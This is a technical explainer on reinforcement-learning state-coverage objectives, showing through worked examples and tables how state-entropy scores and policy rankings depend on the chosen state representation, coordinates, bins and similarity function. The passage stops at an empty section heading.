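# How state-coverage objectives depend on the choice of state representation

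## What do state-coverage objectives measure?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. A designer usually supplies a reward, a number that scores each step the agent takes towards a task. When there is no task yet, a state-coverage objective replaces this reward. It scores the agent on how many different states of its environment it visits and how evenly it visits them. Researchers use these objectives to make agents explore and to train them before a task is specified. The score depends on which states count as different, and therefore on the chosen description of the environment.

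Suppose a robot arm with six joints is bolted to a table on which a small block lies. One can describe the scene by the six joint angles, by the pixels of an overhead camera, or by the position of the block. In one behaviour, the arm moves through every posture it can reach but never touches the block. In another, the hand stays at table height and pushes the block all over the table. Which behaviour covers more states depends on how one describes the scene.

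Waving the arm covers more states than pushing the block if the state is the arm's joint angles, because pushing uses only postures that keep the hand low. If the state is the block's position, waving covers exactly one state. If the state is the camera image, the result depends on the view. The arm fills more of the picture than the block does, so waving changes more pixels, but a close-up of the block would favour pushing. Combining these representations does not help either, as some invented but plausible numbers show.

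| What counts as one state | States covered by waving | States covered by pushing |
|---|---|---|
| A posture of the arm | 1,000 | 100 |
| The block's square, on a grid of 400 | 1 | 400 |
| Posture and square together | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Posture and quarter of the table together | 1,000 | 400 at most |

The last two rows both describe the arm and the block, and differ only in how finely they divide the tabletop. That difference is enough to reverse the ranking.

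### From visits to entropy

The standard model of an agent in an environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution of starting states and a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. If there is a task, the model also includes a reward. "Markov" means that the present state is enough to predict what follows from each action, without knowing the past. A full state of the arm would have to include the joints' speeds and the block's motion, and none of the three descriptions above does.

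A policy is the agent's rule of behaviour: it gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a sequence of states, and the share of time spent in each state is the policy's visitation distribution, d. The usual formula is

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s)

Here Pr(sₜ = s) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. With γ at 0.99, steps beyond the first few hundred hardly count. Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, object that an exploring agent ought to get credit for distant states as well, so they use the long-run share of time instead. Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli (2021), in *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate*,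 average over a fixed number of steps. That number also affects which states the agent covers. In a simulated world of four rooms, a policy they trained to explore over 200 steps kept to the places that were easy to reach and never covered the rooms evenly.

Entropy turns the visitation distribution into a single number:

H(d) = −Σₛ d(s) log d(s)

Entropy is the average of −log d(s), which is larger for rarer states, with each state weighted by its share d(s). An agent that spends a quarter of its time in each of four rooms has an entropy of log 4, about 1.39 in natural logarithms. An agent that spends 97% of its time in one room and 1% in each of the others has an entropy of 0.17. A plain count of visited rooms, which researchers also report as coverage, is four for both agents.

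The maximum entropy for n states is log n, which the agent reaches when it visits all of them equally often. If the arm spreads its visits evenly, waving scores 6.9 and pushing 4.6 when the state is the arm's posture, but waving scores 0 and pushing 6.0 when the state is the square the block occupies. Adamczyk and colleagues, who count state-action pairs, point out that in many environments the dynamics prevent any policy from visiting all pairs equally often, so the maximum may be unattainable.

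Joint angles and positions vary continuously, so the chance of hitting any exact value is zero. The shares then give way to a density f(x), which says how thickly the visits lie around the point x, and the sum becomes an integral known as differential entropy:

h(f) = −∫ f(x) log f(x) dx

Differential entropy can be negative, and its value changes with the units of x, even though its formula resembles the one for discrete entropy.

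### The maximum state-entropy objective

Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, start from an agent without any reward and ask what it could usefully learn. Their proposal is to look for the policy whose visitation distribution has the highest entropy:

maximize H(d) over all policies

The algorithm builds a mixture of policies. In each round, it estimates which states the current mixture visits, sets a temporary reward that is higher for rarely visited states, trains a new policy on that reward and adds it to the mixture. The entropy of the mixture's state visits provably comes close to the highest attainable value if the estimates and the training are good enough.

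The best policy generally has to act at random in at least one state. *SEMDICE* (Lee, Sun and Abbeel, 2025) illustrates this with an example of three states. From the middle state, each of the two actions makes a different outer state unreachable, so only a policy that sometimes takes one action and sometimes the other visits both outer states.

A policy that covers the state space is useful for exploration and pretraining. When rewards are rare, an agent that visits every state will eventually find one, whereas acting at random may never lead to one. In pretraining, the agent trains without a reward and later adapts to a task that its designers did not know in advance.

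Lee and colleagues formally justify pretraining with a worst-case argument from earlier work by Benjamin Eysenbach, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Sergey Levine. The argument assumes that an opponent chooses the task after pretraining. The agent is penalized for any reward it misses and for moving its visitation distribution away from the pretrained one. If the opponent can choose any state as the goal, the worst choice for the agent is the state that the pretrained policy visits least, and moving all visits to that state incurs a penalty of −log d(s). Visiting all states equally often therefore minimizes the worst-case penalty. With 1,000 states visited equally often, the penalty is 6.9 whichever state is the goal, whereas a policy that spends a millionth of its time in some state faces a penalty of 13.8 if that state is the goal.

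The argument is valid under its assumptions, but real tasks do not come from an opponent, and many states are not sensible goals. More importantly, which state is least visited depends on how the environment is divided into states, so the argument supports even coverage only after someone has chosen a division.

Experiments give the practice some support. Lee and colleagues tested their entropy-maximizing algorithm on three simulated robots, including the Jaco robotic arm. Each agent trained for two million steps without a reward, then had 100,000 steps to learn a task, such as moving the arm's gripper to a given target. Across 120 runs, the algorithm adapted better than earlier methods based on state entropy and methods that reward an agent for surprising observations. It did worse than contrastive intrinsic control, which trains an agent in distinguishable skills. So broad coverage is good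 preparation for later learning, but not clearly the best.

### Where the designer chooses

Getting from the environment's state to an entropy estimate takes several steps. Sensors turn the state into an observation, an encoder or a hand-written rule turns the observation into a representation, a metric gives the distance between any two representations, and an estimator turns the distances into an entropy. The environment supplies the state, but a designer can influence every step after that.

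An agent's sensors are usually formalized with a partially observable Markov decision process, which adds a set of observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation in each state. The survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) describes this formalism. For the arm, the observation function depends on where the camera is mounted. *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs* (Zamboni, Cirino and Restelli, 2024) studies agents that maximize the entropy of their observations because they have no access to the states. It derives upper and lower bounds on how well observation entropy approximates state entropy, and these bounds depend only on properties of the observation function. Observation coverage can therefore approximate state coverage to a known degree, but only someone who knows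 how the sensors work can determine that degree.

A single camera image also doesn't show how fast anything in it is moving. The common remedy is to stack several consecutive images and treat the stack as the state, as Seo, Chen and colleagues (2021) do in *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration*.

Designers have the most freedom in choosing the representation. In *Behavior From the Void*, Liu and Abbeel (2021) maximize entropy in an abstract space learned by a neural network. A companion paper, *APS* (2021), writes the objective as H(h), where h = f(s) and f is the encoder. This notation is more explicit than the usual H(s) because it includes the encoder in the quantity that the agent maximizes. In *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026) explain that an agent with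 a learned encoder therefore aims for uniformity over representations rather than raw observations.

Other designers choose the coordinates by hand, even when the full state is available. The state of the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, consists of 29 numbers. Hazan and colleagues kept its two horizontal coordinates and compressed the other 27 numbers into five by a random projection. They then divided each horizontal coordinate into 16 bins and each of the other five numbers into 15, which makes about 194 million possible combinations. Mutti and colleagues also reduced the Ant to seven numbers, but they used its position in three dimensions and four numbers for the orientation of its torso. For a simulated hand, they kept only the joint angles. They write that their algorithm could have handled more dimensions, but that they made the selection to get reliable behaviour that a viewer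 could interpret.

A later experiment in the same paper pretrained the Ant on its two horizontal coordinates alone, to prepare it for learning to travel far from its starting point. The policy pretrained on seven numbers also did well at this task but took longer to learn it. Choosing the coordinates to suit the task is a sensible way to engineer a robot, but it puts some knowledge of the task into an objective meant for unknown tasks.

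Pratticò and colleagues make a similar choice in a maze where an agent steers a ball. The state contains the ball's position and velocity, and the agent uses both to choose actions, but states that differ only in velocity count as one for coverage.

An entropy estimate also depends on which policies' visits it includes. Many algorithms compute entropy from a store of past experience. Lee and colleagues object that this measures everything the agent has done since training began, while the aim was high entropy for the current policy. The store can have high entropy even if each policy visited only a small part of the state space, as long as different policies visited different parts.

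### The nearest-neighbour estimator

When the state space has few dimensions, one can estimate entropy by dividing the space into bins and counting the visits to each. In high-dimensional spaces almost every bin stays empty, so recent work mostly estimates entropy from the distances between visited states.

Suppose the agent has visited N states, and the representation has turned each into a point in m dimensions. For the i-th point, let Rᵢ be the distance to its k-th closest neighbour, where k is a small whole number such as 3 or 4. A ball of radius Rᵢ around the point has volume cRᵢᵐ, with c the volume of a ball of radius one. The ball holds about k of the N points, so the density there is roughly k/(NcRᵢᵐ). Entropy is the average of minus the logarithm of the density, which leads to the estimator that Mutti and colleagues and Seo and colleagues both use:

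Ĥ = (1/N) Σᵢ log(NcRᵢᵐ / k) + log k − ψ(k)

The last two terms correct a bias. The symbol ψ stands for the digamma function, which lies close to the logarithm, so the correction is small. Splitting up the logarithm gives

Ĥ = (m/N) Σᵢ log Rᵢ + constant

The constant depends on N, m and k, which the designer fixes in advance, so the agent can influence only the distances Rᵢ. Seo and colleagues drop the constant and give the agent a reward of log(Rᵢ + 1) for each state, which is larger for states far from others it has seen. Adding one keeps the logarithm finite when two points coincide.

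The formula uses encoded states rather than joint angles, pixels or block positions. It treats two states as nearly the same if the encoder places them close together, even if their consequences are very different. Changing the encoder therefore changes the objective, even if the rest of the program stays the same. Mutti and colleagues note that the choice of metric might significantly affect performance. Straight-line distance worked well for them on joint angles and positions, but they expected that learning from images might need a more carefully chosen metric.

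### Coverage and options

Hazan and colleagues introduce their work with the question of how to find out what is even possible in an environment, and they note that learning without a reward may help an agent reach a variety of goals. From there it is a short step to a broader reading of coverage: an agent that can spread itself over many states has many options. An option, in this sense, is an outcome that the agent could bring about. (Reinforcement learning also uses the word for an action that extends over several steps, which is a different matter.)

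High state entropy indicates that an agent has many options only if the agent, rather than chance, determines where it ends up. An agent that visits n states must be able to reach each of them, but it may reach them by luck. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, construct a three-state environment in which one opening action would reveal an unknown fact about how the environment works. Every policy that maximizes state entropy skips that action, lets the agent land in a random state and keeps it there. The visits are spread out when averaged over many runs, but in any one run the agent stays in a single, randomly selected state.

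Treating state coverage as a count of the options a robot has shown also requires a rule for which outcomes count as different. For example, if we count arm postures, a robot that waves its arm has shown a thousand options and a robot that pushes a block has shown a hundred. If we instead count the squares on which the block has lain, the waving robot has shown one option and the pushing robot four hundred.

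## Why does state entropy change when the state description changes?

Suppose a robot drives along a straight track, and one engineer records its distance from the start, x, while another records x². Each can be calculated from the other, so both records contain the same information. Yet the engineers get different values for the differential entropy of the robot's visits, and they may disagree about which of two policies covers more of the track. Differential entropy measures how spread out the visits are in a given coordinate, which depends on how long each part of the track is in that coordinate.

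### The change-of-variables rule

Let X be the robot's position at a random moment, with density f, and let Y = g(X) be the new coordinate, where g is smooth and one-to-one. A short piece of track of length dx in the old coordinate has length |g′(x)| dx in the new one. The robot spends just as much time there as before, so dividing the old density by the stretch |g′(x)| gives the new density:

f_Y(g(x)) = f(x) / |g′(x)|

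Taking minus the logarithm of both sides and averaging over the visits turns the densities into entropies:

h(g(X)) = h(X) + E log |g′(X)|

where E stands for the average. If the state has several coordinates, the derivative becomes the Jacobian J, the matrix of the derivatives of each new coordinate with respect to each old one. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which the change stretches a small volume:

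h(g(X)) = h(X) + E log |det J(X)|

StatProofBook's *Non-invariance of the differential entropy under change of variables* gives the same proof with every integral written out. The rule goes back to Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Shannon concluded that the entropy of a continuous variable measures randomness "relative to an assumed standard", namely a coordinate system in which equal small volumes get equal weight.

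An invertible change of coordinates adds a term to the state entropy, equal to the average log of the local stretch over the states the agent visits. Entropy rises for a policy that stays where the new coordinates expand the state space and falls for one that stays where they shrink it. Shifting the origin or rotating the axes leaves entropy unchanged because neither stretches the space. Going from metres to centimetres adds log 100, about 4.6, for each dimension. Every policy gains the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change, and the same is true of any invertible linear change of coordinates. Under a nonlinear change, the gain can depend on which states a policy visits.

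The extra term equals the average reward an agent would get if it received log |det J(s)| for each visit to a state s. Maximizing entropy in the new coordinates is therefore the same as maximizing entropy in the old ones plus a reward for visiting the magnified regions. Choosing a nonlinear representation in effect adds this reward, even if the designer does not code it explicitly.

The rule applies only to one-to-one changes of coordinates. A camera or encoder that gives several states the same description loses the differences between them, and no stretching factor can account for that loss.

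### A ranking that reverses

Suppose policy A spreads its visits evenly over positions 0 to 1 on the track, and policy B spreads them evenly over positions 3 to 3.8. An even spread over a length L has entropy log L, so in x policy A covers more, with entropy 0 compared to log 0.8, or −0.22, for policy B.

The second engineer uses y = x², which stretches the track by a factor of 2x at position x. The stretch is below 1 near the start and about 6.8 around position 3.4. Averaging the logarithm of the stretch over each policy's visits gives the following result.

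| | Policy A (0 to 1) | Policy B (3 to 3.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy in x | 0 | −0.22 |
| Average of log 2x | −0.31 | 1.91 |
| Entropy in x² | −0.31 | 1.69 |

After squaring, policy B has the higher entropy, by two nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). Neither policy has changed, and both calculations are exact, so more data would not settle the disagreement. Squaring is also a plausible choice. If x were the robot's speed instead of its position, x² would be proportional to its kinetic energy, and trying many speeds is a different goal from trying many energies.

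An agent that visits the values of one coordinate evenly will usually visit the values of another unevenly. MIT's *Lecture 15*, notes from an information theory course, gives the example of a variable x distributed uniformly between 0 and 2. Its cube ranges from 0 to 8, but half the time it lies between 0 and 1, which is only an eighth of the range. An agent that covers x evenly would therefore visit low values of x³ more often than high ones.

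The extra term also affects what trained agents do. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show this in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* for the entropy of an agent's actions, which many algorithms reward to keep behaviour varied. They trained a simulated leg with 80 muscles to walk. The policy draws a number for each muscle from a bell curve, and a smooth function squeezes that number into the permitted range from 0 to 1. Rewarding entropy before the squeezing favours wide bell curves wherever their centres lie, while rewarding it afterwards adds the extra term, which penalizes extreme values because the squeezing compresses them most.

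With entropy measured before the squeezing, 71% of the muscle commands ended up within 5% of a limit. Changing only where the program measured entropy, from before the squeezing to after it, reduced this to 19%. Without any entropy reward, it was 30%. In a second task, making a simulated dog stand, He and colleagues replaced the entropy reward with a plain penalty on off-centre commands. The penalty centred the commands about as well, which is consistent with the extra term acting as a hidden reward. However, the resulting policies differed in how much they varied and how well they performed. These results concern actions, but the same rule applies to states.

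### Distances between neighbours

The extra term enters the nearest-neighbour estimate through the distances between visits. Squaring the position leaves two visits near 0.5 about 0.01 apart, but increases the distance between two visits near 3.4 from 0.01 to about 0.068. In general, changing the description multiplies the distance Rᵢ from a visit to its k-th neighbour by about the local stretch, which adds the logarithm of the stretch to log Rᵢ. The average of these logarithms over all visits is the extra term. In several dimensions, the same argument applies to the volume of the ball around each visit.

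*Estimating Mutual Information* reviews the derivation of the estimator, which starts from a space that already has a metric. The only approximation is that the density is constant within each ball. More visits make the balls smaller and the approximation better, so the estimate converges to the entropy in the coordinates the designer supplied. In *Behavior From the Void*, a neural network supplies the coordinates, and it learns from observations that the agent's policy produces. How much the network stretches the space around a given state can therefore change during training, which can change the reward for visiting that state even if the agent's visits stay the same.

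In practice the estimator is more sensitive to coordinates than the exact entropy is. If the reward is log Rᵢ, where Rᵢ is the distance from a visit to its k-th neighbour, a change of units adds the same amount to every reward. If the reward is log(Rᵢ + 1), which *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Value-Conditional State Entropy Exploration* (2023) also uses, a change of units can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose Rᵢ is 0.5 metres at every visit under a regular policy, while under a patchy policy it is 0.1 metres at half the visits and 2 metres at the other half. The patchy policy has the higher mean reward when distances are in metres (0.60 against 0.41), but the regular policy has the higher mean reward when they are in centimetres (3.93 against 3.85).

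| Average reward | Regular policy | Patchy policy |
|---|---|---|
| log R, in metres | −0.69 | −0.80 |
| log R, in centimetres | 3.91 | 3.80 |
| log(R + 1), in metres | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| log(R + 1), in centimetres | 3.93 | 3.85 |

When distances are measured in metres, the 1 added to them is large compared with the short distances. This weakens the penalty for crowding, so the patchy policy scores higher. The added 1 has little effect when the distances are in centimetres.

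Units also matter when a state combines different quantities, such as a joint angle in radians and a position in metres. Recording the position in millimetres adds the same constant, log 1,000, to the exact entropy of every policy. But it makes position dominate the distances between states, so two states with very different joint angles can be nearest neighbours if their positions are similar. With a limited number of visits, the entropy estimate then depends almost entirely on position.

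*Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) deals with this by putting all the training methods it compares on one scale. In each environment, it subtracts the same mean from every method's observations and divides them by the same standard deviation, both calculated from a pool to which each method contributes an equal number of states. If each method's observations were divided by their own standard deviation instead, a policy that ranged ten times as far in every direction would lose log 10 of entropy per dimension, which is its whole advantage. The shared scale makes the comparison consistent, but the entropy is still that of standardized sensor readings.

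### Bins and rooms

Dividing the state space into bins and counting visits might seem to avoid the problem, since the bins are discrete. But someone has to decide where the bins lie. If a bin of width Δ is narrow enough for the density to be nearly constant in it, the chance of finding the agent there is about f(x)Δ. Putting these chances into the formula for discrete entropy gives

H ≈ −Σ f(x)Δ log(f(x)Δ) ≈ h − log Δ

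In m dimensions, with bins of width Δ along each, the last term becomes m log Δ. Halving the bin width adds log 2 to the entropy per dimension, so the entropy grows without limit as the bins shrink. TU Berlin's *Differential Entropy*, from a course on communications, therefore describes differential entropy as entropy minus an infinite constant, which also explains how it can be negative. The values are meaningful only for comparing policies, and only if the bins are the same for both.

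Bins of equal width in x have unequal widths in x², so binning leads to the same disagreement as before. With bins 0.1 wide in position, policy A fills ten bins and policy B fills eight, giving entropies of 2.3 and 2.1. If the bins are instead 0.1 wide in squared position, the entropy is 2.1 for A and 4.0 for B.

For bins of unequal width, Daniels, D'Ambrosia and colleagues (2026), in *The Entropy of Floating-Point Numbers*, prove an exact formula:

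H = h − E log Δ(X) + D

Here Δ(X) is the width of the bin containing X, and D corrects for uneven density within bins and is small when the bins are narrow. Narrowing the bins in a region gives that region more weight in the entropy, just as stretching the coordinates there does.

Even the format computers use to store numbers is a grid of this kind. Floating-point numbers, the usual format for fractions, have as many values between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4, so the gaps widen as the numbers grow. Suppose someone tried to avoid choosing bins by treating every position the computer can store as a separate state. Policy A, which stays near zero, would then have about 2.3 nats more entropy than policy B, compared with 0.22 nats more in ordinary position.

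The formulas require bins that are small compared with the area a policy covers. Coarser bins can reverse an entropy ranking without any stretching. Suppose one agent divides its time equally between four spots in one room, and another does so between two spots in different rooms. On a fine grid, the first agent has entropy ln 4, about 1.39, and the second has ln 2, about 0.69. With one bin per room, the first agent has entropy 0 and the second still has ln 2.

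The chain rule of entropy accounts for the reversal:

H(spot) = H(room) + H(spot | room)

The last term is the average entropy of the spots within a room. All of the first agent's entropy comes from variety within its room, and all of the second agent's comes from variety between rooms. Merging spots into rooms removes the last term, so coarser bins can never raise entropy, but they can reduce one policy's entropy to zero while leaving another's unchanged. Whether movement within a room should count depends on what the agent is for, and using a finer grid means counting it.

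### An irrelevant switch

The chain rule also gives the value of a detail that has no bearing on anything else. Put a lamp in the environment that the agent can switch on and off and that affects nothing. A full description of the state includes the lamp, so the entropy becomes

H(place, lamp) = H(place) + H(lamp | place)

The last term is at most ln 2, which the agent reaches by leaving the lamp on half the time in every place. Doubling the number of places it visits equally often would raise the entropy by the same amount. Ten independent lamps can add at most 6.93 to the entropy. An agent that stays in one place and keeps all combinations of the ten lamps equally frequent therefore scores slightly higher than an agent that visits 1,000 places equally often and leaves the lamps off, which scores 6.91.

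The lamp is a distraction because the agent can operate it, which takes time away from exploring. If the lamp flickered at random in the same way everywhere, it would add the same amount to every policy's entropy and would not change how the policies rank.

Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Action Entropy*, met a similar problem when they trained a program to repair computer models of microbes' metabolism by adding and deleting chemical reactions. Many sets of edits make the same repair and differ only in superfluous changes. If a repair has n equivalent versions, a reward for the entropy of the raw edits favours it by log n over an equally good repair with one version. They therefore removed the superfluous changes, grouped equivalent sets of edits and rewarded variety among the groups.

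With the grouping, the program found a working repair within 32 attempts for 20.1% of 2,212 metabolic models it had not seen in training. The figure was 17.9% without any reward for variety and 17.1% with a reward for the entropy of raw edits, so rewarding variety among raw edits did not help. The gain from the full method is modest, and the grouping may not explain all of it, because the method also gave less credit to repairs that merely resembled one another. The grouping relied on a simulation that tests whether a repaired model grows as the real microbe does. An agent that explores before it has a task has no such test for whether a detail of the state, such as a lamp, matters.

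### Coordinates that flatten a policy

Some coordinates make a very uneven policy look perfectly even. Let F(x) be the share of visits that lie at or below x, the cumulative distribution of the policy, and use u = F(x) as the new coordinate. Half the visits then have u below 0.5, a tenth have u below 0.1, and in general

Pr(F(X) ≤ u) = Pr(X ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = u

So u is uniform between 0 and 1. The change-of-variables rule gives the same result. The derivative of F is the density f, so the extra term is E log f(X), which equals −h(X) and cancels the original entropy. The new entropy is 0, the highest possible on an interval of length one.

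For example, suppose a policy in a corridor of length one spends 97% of its time spread evenly over the first tenth and 3% spread evenly over the rest. Its entropy is −2.10, while a policy that covers the whole corridor evenly has entropy 0. The flattening coordinate stretches the first tenth to 97% of the length. In this coordinate, the first policy has entropy 0 and the second has −2.83.

The lopsided policy now also has higher entropy than every other policy. If a coordinate makes the density p uniform, any density q has entropy E log(p/q) in that coordinate, with the average taken over q, which is never positive and is zero only if q and p are the same. Any policy that visits every part of the corridor at least occasionally therefore achieves the best possible coverage in some coordinate system. But no single coordinate system makes every policy optimal, and once the coordinates are fixed,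 the objective has a definite answer.

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) uses flattening to argue against programs that flag a data point as abnormal when its density is low. The argument starts from the principle that describing an object differently should not make it abnormal. In flattening coordinates every point has the same density, so these programs cannot single out any point. Flattening also works in many dimensions if one flattens the first coordinate, then the second given the first, and so on. Other one-to-one maps can give each point any density, so they can make common points rare and rare points common.

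The argument also applies to exploration, because an agent that maximizes entropy gets more reward where its visit density is low. As Le Lan and Dinh stress, the difficulty remains even when the density is known perfectly. Nobody picking coordinates by hand would give 97% of the length to a tenth of a corridor, so the argument shows that distortion is possible, but not how large it is in practice. It does show that whether coverage is even depends on the coordinates as well as the behaviour.

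### What does not change

Renaming or renumbering the states does not change discrete entropy. The formula uses only the share of time spent in each state, so renaming can at most reorder the terms of the sum. But dividing the states differently, such as by splitting a room into several spots, can change the entropy.

Mutual information does not depend on coordinates either, even for continuous variables. It measures how much one variable reveals about another, for instance how much an agent's action reveals about the state that follows:

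I(X; Z) = E log [ f(x, z) / (f(x) f(z)) ]

Kraskov and colleagues prove that mutual information stays the same when X and Z are each given new coordinates. The joint density in the numerator changes by the stretching factors of both variables. In the denominator, f(x) changes by the factor for X and f(z) by the factor for Z, so the factors cancel. Shannon relied on the same cancellation in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, where the capacity of a communication channel is a difference between two entropies, and a change of coordinates shifts both by the same amount. Mutual information is defined between two variables, so it cannot simply replace the entropy of visits as a measure of coverage. Empowerment, a measure of an agent's influence on its future, is based on mutual information.

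The third invariant quantity, relative entropy, can express coverage directly. It measures how far the density of visits f is from a reference density q:

D(f‖q) = E log [ f(X) / q(X) ]

*Relative entropy*, a chapter of Strimmer Lab's online statistics notes, explains that a change of coordinates divides the densities f and q by the same stretching factor, which cancels in the ratio f/q. This requires q to change along with f. A reference that is uniform in x must become the matching non-uniform density in x², because it has to assign the same probability to the same stretch of track.

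If the reference q is uniform, relative entropy equals a constant minus differential entropy. Maximizing differential entropy therefore brings the state distribution as close as possible to uniform in the chosen coordinates. For the track example, we compare the two policies against two references over positions 0 to 4, one uniform in x and the other uniform in x². Lower relative entropy means better coverage.

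| Reference | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Even in x | 1.39 | 1.61 |
| Even in x² | 3.08 | 1.08 |

Each value in the table is the same whether one calculates it in x or in x², so the two engineers can now agree while keeping their own records. They still have to decide which row to use.

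## Does writing the similarity measure into the objective remove the choice?

The two engineers on the track could agree on their numbers once they had named a reference density. Several research groups have similarly written the choice into the exploration objective instead of leaving it implicit in the coordinates. They specify either how often the agent should visit each state or how similar any two states are.

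### A target for the visits

Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, start from a target distribution p* over states. They train a policy to bring its visitation distribution d as close to the target as possible, measured by relative entropy. Minimizing D(d‖p*) is the same as

maximize H(d) + E log p*(s)

with the average taken over the agent's visits. The agent is thus maximizing state entropy plus a reward of log p*(s), which is constant if the target is uniform.

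This reward has the same form as the extra term that a change of coordinates produces. Maximizing entropy in new coordinates therefore amounts to matching a target proportional to how much those coordinates stretch the space locally. For the engineer who records x², the target distribution over x is proportional to x. On a track four metres long, that target gives the last metre seven times as many visits as the first. Having to write p* down would make this preference explicit.

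Lee and colleagues suggest that a roboticist could give dangerous states a low target, or that a program could learn the target from data about human preferences. In their experiments, they set the target by hand. One experiment used a simulated arm with a block on a table, much like the example at the start. The target was uniform over the arm's joints and the block's configuration, but it gave little weight to states in which the block had fallen off the table, and it favoured small actions and an arm close to the block. Favouring an arm close to the block largely settles whether waving the arm or pushing the block counts as better coverage. For a three-fingered robot hand that turns a handle, the target was uniform over the handle's angle, so the fingers' postures did not count.

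On the real hand, policies trained in simulation turned the handle further and through a wider range of angles than soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that rewards varied actions. On the simulated arm, the method reached a state entropy at least as high as earlier exploration methods did. Lee and colleagues concede that this comparison is somewhat unfair, since their method maximizes state entropy. They also gave the other exploration methods the same preferences as a reward. The results therefore support the matching algorithm but do not show that this target was better than another.

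A more general version comes from Gu, Mitra and Javidi (2026), in *From Relative Entropy to Minimax*. The designer supplies a weight w for each pair of state and action, and a number ρ of at least 1 that controls how strongly the objective favours neglected pairs. If d is the share of time the agent spends on a pair, one more visit to it is worth

(w/d)^ρ

Suppose the ratio of share to weight is five times as high for one pair as for another. A visit to the pair with the lower ratio is then worth five times as much as a visit to the other when ρ is 1, and 125 times as much when ρ is 3. As ρ grows, the objective approaches a worst-case criterion that depends only on the pair with the lowest ratio.

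If the agent can match the weights exactly, doing so is optimal for every ρ. The value of ρ matters only when the dynamics make an exact match impossible and the agent has to neglect something. What the agent should cover depends on the weights, which the theory takes as given.

Gu and colleagues show how to set the weights when the aim is to estimate the environment's transition probabilities. State-action pairs with unpredictable outcomes need more visits, and setting each pair's weight to the square root of the variance of its outcome, with ρ at 2, minimizes the average estimation error. But this average is taken over a given list of states, so splitting one state into two makes its errors count twice.

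### Demonstrations as a guide

A designer who cannot list the useful states may still have recordings of useful behaviour. Wagenmaker, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Behavioral Exploration*, use such demonstrations to narrow down what counts as coverage. They assume a function φ that turns each state into a list of features, and define the coverage of a set of visited states as

cov = 1 / tr[(Σ φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ + λI)⁻¹]

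The sum runs over the visits, tr sums a matrix's diagonal, and the small constant λ keeps the inverse finite. If the features only identify the state, the expression becomes 1 / Σₛ 1/(N(s) + λ), where N(s) is the number of visits to s. For a fixed total number of visits, its value is largest when the visits are spread evenly across states. Wagenmaker and colleagues bring in the demonstrations by keeping only the directions in feature space that the demonstrators covered to some minimum degree.

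In practice, the method trains a network to imitate the demonstrators, given what the agent has already visited and how much coverage the demonstrator's next steps added. Given a high coverage value, the trained network chooses actions that a demonstrator might have taken but that lead somewhere new.

With this approach, a simulated four-legged robot found hidden goals in a maze sooner than it did with the comparison methods. The robot could have explored a vast range of body postures, but the demonstrations contained ordinary walking motions, so it explored the maze instead. In a simulated benchmark of 90 household tasks, a robot had to find out by trial which task the experimenters had in mind. With the approach, it needed between a third and half as many attempts as a policy that only imitated the demonstrations.

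Demonstrations are a sensible guide to which behaviour is useful, but they cannot replace the choice of features. Suppose a designer multiplies one feature by ten and leaves the demonstrations as they are. If we ignore λ and assume the features vary independently, that feature's contribution to the trace falls by a factor of a hundred, so the agent gains little by covering it better. The agent also picks up the demonstrators' habits, including the omission of useful actions that nobody tried.

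### Entropy with a similarity function

A target distribution specifies how much each state counts, but not whether two states are nearly the same. Ecologists face this problem when they measure diversity. A forest with ten species of beetle is less diverse than one with ten species from different branches of the animal kingdom. In 2012, Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold proposed a family of diversity measures that take similarity into account, and *GAIT* (Gallego, Vani and colleagues, 2019) brought it into machine learning.

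The measure needs a function k(x, x′) that gives the similarity of any two states, from 0 for entirely different to 1 for identical. (The letter k no longer stands for a number of neighbours.) For a distribution p, the average similarity of a state x to a randomly drawn state x′ is

p_k(x) = E k(x, x′)

A state with a high p_k is typical of what the agent visits. Geometry-aware entropy replaces the probability in the usual formula with this typicality:

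H_k(p) = −E log p_k(x)

If k is 1 for identical states and 0 for all others, a random draw resembles x only when it is x. Then p_k(x) equals p(x), and H_k is ordinary Shannon entropy. If k is 1 for every pair, H_k is zero whatever the agent does.

Gallego and colleagues illustrate the cases in between with three points, of which A and B are very similar and C is different from both. Shannon entropy is highest when each point has a third of the probability. Geometry-aware entropy is highest when A and B have 27.3% each and C has 45.4%. Its maximum is about log 2, the Shannon maximum for two points, instead of log 3. If A and B were identical, merging them would not change the geometry-aware entropy. A similarity function that ignores the irrelevant lamp and treats duplicate options as identical would therefore stop the agent from increasing entropy by switching the lamp or alternating between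 the duplicates, but someone must first decide that the lamp is irrelevant and that the options are duplicates.

H_k stays the same under a change of coordinates if each pair of states keeps its similarity. But designers usually calculate similarity from the distance between states, which depends on the coordinates. In the track example, policy A covers positions 0 to 1 and policy B covers 3 to 3.8, and we now assume that similarity falls off exponentially with distance.

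| Similarity based on | H_k of policy A | H_k of policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in x | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Distance in x² | 0.31 | 1.2 |

The ranking reverses just as it did with differential entropy. The disagreement is now about k, which both engineers can see in the formula.

### When the program learns the similarity

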